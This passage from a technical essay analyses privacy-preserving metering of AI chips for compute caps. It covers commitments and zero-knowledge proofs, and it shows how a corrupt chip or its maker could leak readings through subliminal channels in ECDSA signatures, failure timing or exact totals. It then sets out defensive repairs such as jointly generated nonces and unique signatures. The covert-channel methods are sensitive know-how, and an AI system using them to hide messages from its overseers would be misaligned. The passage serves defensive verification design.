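| Number of reports each chip has made | Visible in the sequence numbers | Visible or hidden |
| Time of each report | Visible if the message states it | Visible or hidden |
| Signatures | Visible | Hidden |
| Readings | Hidden unless the verifier knows the random values | Hidden |
| Total | Hidden or revealed | Hidden or revealed |

The upper bound in the right-hand column comes from the size of the circuit. If the circuit has room for 32,768 readings and the operator leaves the unused places empty, the verifier learns only that the fleet has at most 16,384 chips. Empty places take as long to prove as full ones, so at 60 milliseconds per signature the proof for the example fleet would take 33 minutes instead of 20.

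Published metering protocols hide less than this. Rial and Danezis prove that the supplier learns nothing about consumption except the bill and the number of readings. In the 2016 protocol by Rial and colleagues, the verifier also sees which meters contributed and how many readings came from each.

### When the surrounding data matter

Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed gives the maximum computing the operator could have done. The timing of reports can show when chips were switched off, moved or repaired. The evidence that such patterns are sensitive comes from other kinds of metering. Rial and colleagues cite research that worked out intimate details of people's daily lives from their electricity use, and note that road-toll records show where drivers have been.

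Sequence numbers can reveal the total. If a chip signs one reading for every hour it works, a last reading numbered 430 means 430 hours of work, and the verifier can estimate the fleet's use by adding up each chip's last number. Chips should therefore report on a fixed schedule, whether busy or idle. The operator can also hold all the messages until the end of the month, so their arrival times reveal nothing.

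A chip that reports to two verifiers needs two sets of sequence numbers; otherwise, each verifier can see how many reports went to the other. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) solves a similar problem for security keys, the small USB devices that sign login requests. Many of these keys have a single counter for all websites, so websites can track a user by comparing counter values. True2F fits 100 separate counters into 6 kilobytes of flash memory, while the usual method would need over 400 kilobytes.

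A cap on a whole fleet requires somebody to hold a complete list of its chips, which limits the value of hiding how many there are. If the verifier holds the list, hiding the chips' identities gains the operator little and makes stolen keys harder to trace. Hiding them from outsiders is more useful. An inspectorate could check the list and publish a hash of it, and the operator could then prove to everyone else that it had counted every listed chip without showing them the list.

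### If the verifier's side made the chip

Rial and Danezis prove their main protocol secure when only one party is dishonest, and then consider two parties conspiring. A household and a supplier have no reason to conspire against a meter. Tamper resistance rules out a conspiracy between the household and the meter. The protocol doesn't protect the household if the meter and the supplier conspire.

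Once the meter is installed, it cannot communicate directly with the supplier, so the supplier has to prepare the fraud in advance. This is easy because the supplier usually provides the meter. The supplier can choose the seed of the meter's random number generator, the starting value that determines every later output. It then knows the random value in each commitment without receiving a message from the meter. A state verifying a rival's fleet would be in the same position as the supplier if its own companies had made the chips.

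Suppose the verifier in the modulo-23 example receives the commitment 4 and knows the random value is 4. It calculates h^4 = 3^4 ≡ 12 and divides the commitment by the result to get 4 / 12 ≡ 8. Since 8 = 2^3, the reading is 3.

In a large group, the verifier calculates h^(−r) · C = g^m and still has to find m. If m has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion, trying them all would be slow. The verifier can instead write m as 2^20 · b + a, where a and b are unknown and both below 2^20. It makes a table of the values from g^0 to g^(2^20 − 1), then divides g^m by g^(2^20) repeatedly until the result appears in the table. The number of divisions is b, and the exponent of the matching entry is a.

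The search takes at most about a million (2^20) group operations, and the same table works for every chip. Judging by the earlier times for signature checks, each operation takes about a microsecond, so one processor core can find a reading in about a second and 20,000 readings in under six hours.

Counting single FLOPs slows the search but does not prevent it. A chip's monthly use in the example fleet fits in 72 bits. Pollard's kangaroo, a search method that needs little memory, takes about twice the square root of the number of possibilities. Here that is 2^37 operations, or 38 hours on one core. CryptoSlate's *How malicious hardware wallet firmware can leak your Bitcoin seed phrase* describes thieves using the same method to recover secrets from the signatures of corrupted wallets. The verifier could also search for the whole fleet's total, which fits in 85 bits. That would take about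 three and a half hours on 1,000 cores, so the range proof would no longer hide the total.

### The remedy proposed in 2010

Rial and Danezis also describe a version of their protocol that withstands this attack. The meter makes no commitments. It signs the plain consumption, the time and the counter d, and gives them to the household. The household then does the following:

1. It commits to the consumption and the time, using random values that it picks itself.
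2. It proves in zero knowledge that it has the meter's signature on the committed numbers and on d, which it shows to the supplier.
3. It combines this with the usual proof that it applied the right line of the tariff.

Signed readings were proposed in the same paper as signed commitments for smart meters, because they keep the supplier from seeing anything that the meter's random numbers could have influenced. Backes and colleagues later built the same protection into their definition of privacy, which covers the case where the verifier chose the device's signing key.

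This requires one more hidden signature per reading and rules out the fast billing protocol, which handled about 10,000 times as many readings per second as the general one. Rial and colleagues still made hidden signatures the standard in 2016.

### Messages hidden in signatures

Even if the commitments are sound, a corrupt chip can send messages through its signatures. This danger first came up in a plan to prove a total. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recounts that in 1978 the United States considered letting the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos, without revealing which silos held them. The Soviet Union wanted signed messages that the United States could not forge, but Simmons realised that the signatures could carry hidden information. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol*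 (2018), a suitably designed Soviet cryptographic module could have transmitted the missiles' locations inside the American answers. The National Security Agency thought this possible in theory but easy to prevent.

ECDSA leaves room for such messages because the same data has many valid signatures. In the small example earlier, the private key was 3, the hash was 5 and the random number 4 gave the signature (3, 13). The random number 2 gives (6, 2), which is also valid. A corrupt chip could produce a signature whose first number is odd after a busy hour and even after an idle hour. To send ten bits instead of one, it would try random numbers until the signature ended in those ten bits, which would take about a thousand tries on average.

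A verifier that knows the chip's private key can receive far more, because it can calculate the random number from the signature as (e + rd)/s. For (6, 2), this is (5 + 6 · 3)/2 = 23/2, which is 2 modulo 19. On P-256, the random number has about 256 bits, enough to record whether the chip was busy or idle in each hour for ten days. Simmons gives a similar capacity, a couple of hundred bits, for the most popular signature schemes of 1998, up from a couple of bits when he discovered the problem.

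The operator can't find the message by inspecting the signatures, because an encrypted message looks like an ordinary random number. Simmons reports in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. *How Perfect Offline Wallets Can Still Leak Bitcoin Private Keys* (2015) describes a version for DSA and ECDSA in which only the maker of the corrupt device can read the message.

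### Why the proof blocks these messages

In the signed-reading design, the signature is a secret input to the proof. The operator makes the proof on its own computer with its own random numbers. Because the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier can't tell which valid signature the operator used. Proofs made with (3, 13) and (6, 2) would look the same.

Rial and colleagues apply this rule even when the signed value is public. Their meter signs a count of readings at the end of each period, and the household keeps that signature inside the proof because a corrupt meter could have hidden a message in it.

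The verifier still sees a few things from the meter, and Rial and colleagues set conditions for each. The meter should create its public keys before it takes any readings, so that the keys can't depend on consumption. Each count must have only one valid encoding, or a meter could send a message by choosing between, say, "7" and "07". The number of readings should be the same in every period. The meter must also have no other way to reach the supplier. This condition is harder to meet in a data centre than in a home, because an AI chip handles large amounts of network traffic.

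An exact total can also carry a message. Suppose every chip from a corrupt maker rounds its count to a multiple of 1,000, except for one that adds 437. The last three digits of the fleet's total would then be 437, and the change would be too small for anyone to notice. The operator avoids this risk by proving only that the total is within the limit.

### Repairing the commitments

The operator is allowed to know the random value in a commitment, because that value hides the reading only from the verifier, and binding doesn't depend on keeping it secret. So the operator can help choose it. For each reading, the chip adds its own random value to one from the operator and uses the sum. If the operator's value is random and secret, even a verifier that knows the chip's seed learns nothing from the commitment.

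Alternatively, the chip can use the shared-key method from smart metering, with a key that the operator picks and loads. If the chip used a different random value, the operator would notice because the recomputed commitment wouldn't match.

Both repairs take almost no extra computation. The first needs one more message from the operator for each reading, and the second needs one secret key per chip. But the chip holds that key, which is only 20 bytes long in Microsoft's version. A corrupt chip could hide the key in a single signature, and the verifier could then open every commitment. So repairing the commitments is not enough if the signatures can still carry messages.

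### Repairing the signatures

The operator can't choose the random number in an ECDSA signature, because anyone who knows it can calculate the chip's private key. Dauterman and colleagues solve this by having the security key and the user's computer create the random number together. For an AI chip and its operator, the steps would be:

1. The operator picks a random number v and sends the chip a commitment to it.
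2. The chip picks its own random number v′ and sends the operator the curve point v′G.
3. The operator reveals v, and the chip checks it against the commitment.
4. The chip signs with the random number v + v′.
5. The operator adds vG to v′G and checks that the signature used the resulting point.

The chip has to fix v′ before it receives v, so it can't choose the sum to encode a message. The operator has to fix v first and never learns v′, so it can't choose the sum either. The chip still has one bit of freedom, since (r, s) and (r, −s) are both valid signatures. The operator removes it by picking one of the two at random. In the small example, (3, 13) becomes (3, 6) half the time.

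The device does two scalar multiplications for each signature instead of one. On a security key with a 24 MHz processor, a login took 57 milliseconds, up from 23 without the protection. Dauterman and colleagues needed only new firmware, and the result is an ordinary ECDSA signature, so websites needed no changes. The extra work would be negligible for an AI chip signing one reading an hour, but the chip would have to exchange messages with the operator every time it signed.

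Makers of Bitcoin wallets face the same threat. In Blockstream's *Anti-Exfil*, the computer supplies random data that the wallet must mix into each signature's random number. The computer then deletes the data. Bitcoin Optech's *Exfiltration-resistant signing* lists 2026 draft standards for this kind of protection, so the idea is in use but not yet settled.

Another option is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. *Subversion resilient signature schemes* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) proves that such schemes resist every attack that goes undetected. Dauterman and colleagues name two such schemes, BLS and a form of RSA. If the operator also chose the key, the reading and its label would determine every bit of the message, leaving the chip no way to vary it.

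Unique signatures need no extra exchange with the operator, but the chip has to support the scheme. With 2,048-bit RSA, each signature takes 256 bytes instead of 64, so the fleet's 20,000 messages would grow from 2.4 to 6.3 megabytes. BLS signatures are short but rely on pairings, which the NSA flagged in its December advisory. A large quantum computer would break both RSA and BLS. Ed25519 is not a substitute, because a corrupt chip could ignore the rule for deriving its random number, and the operator couldn't detect this without the private key.

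An operator that loaded a seed for the signing key into the chip could check everything by recomputing each signature. Dauterman and colleagues reject this for security keys because a thief who broke into the computer could steal the seed. It would defeat the purpose of a metering chip, because the operator could sign any reading.

### Re-randomising the commitments

The operator could also leave the chip unchanged and disguise its commitments. Multiplying a commitment by h^t, for a random t, gives a new commitment to the same reading. In the modulo-23 example, the chip's commitment is 4. With t = 5, the operator gets 4 · 3^5 ≡ 6, which opens to the same reading, 3, with the random value 9 (the chip's random value, 4, plus t). A verifier that knows only the chip's random value can no longer recover the reading.

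However, the chip signed the 4, not the 6, and showing the verifier the 4 would make the disguise useless. The operator therefore has to prove in zero knowledge that the new commitment matches one the chip signed, which puts the signature check back inside the proof. The operator would do as much work as with signed readings, plus a scalar multiplication for each commitment, so the chip's commitments would save it no work. This repair makes sense mainly for chips that are already in use and can't sign anything else.

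### What a corrupt chip can still do

A chip can also send a message by failing deliberately. Dauterman and colleagues calculate that a device can leak about log₂(T + 1) bits over T uses through the timing of its failure. A chip that makes 720 reports a month can leak about 9.5 bits in that month if the operator replaces it after its first failure. If the operator tolerates missing reports and the verifier can see which ones are missing, each report can carry a bit, and the chip can leak 720 bits a month. With signed readings, the operator can use the proof to hide the gaps from the verifier, as long as the verifier needs only the first and last readings.
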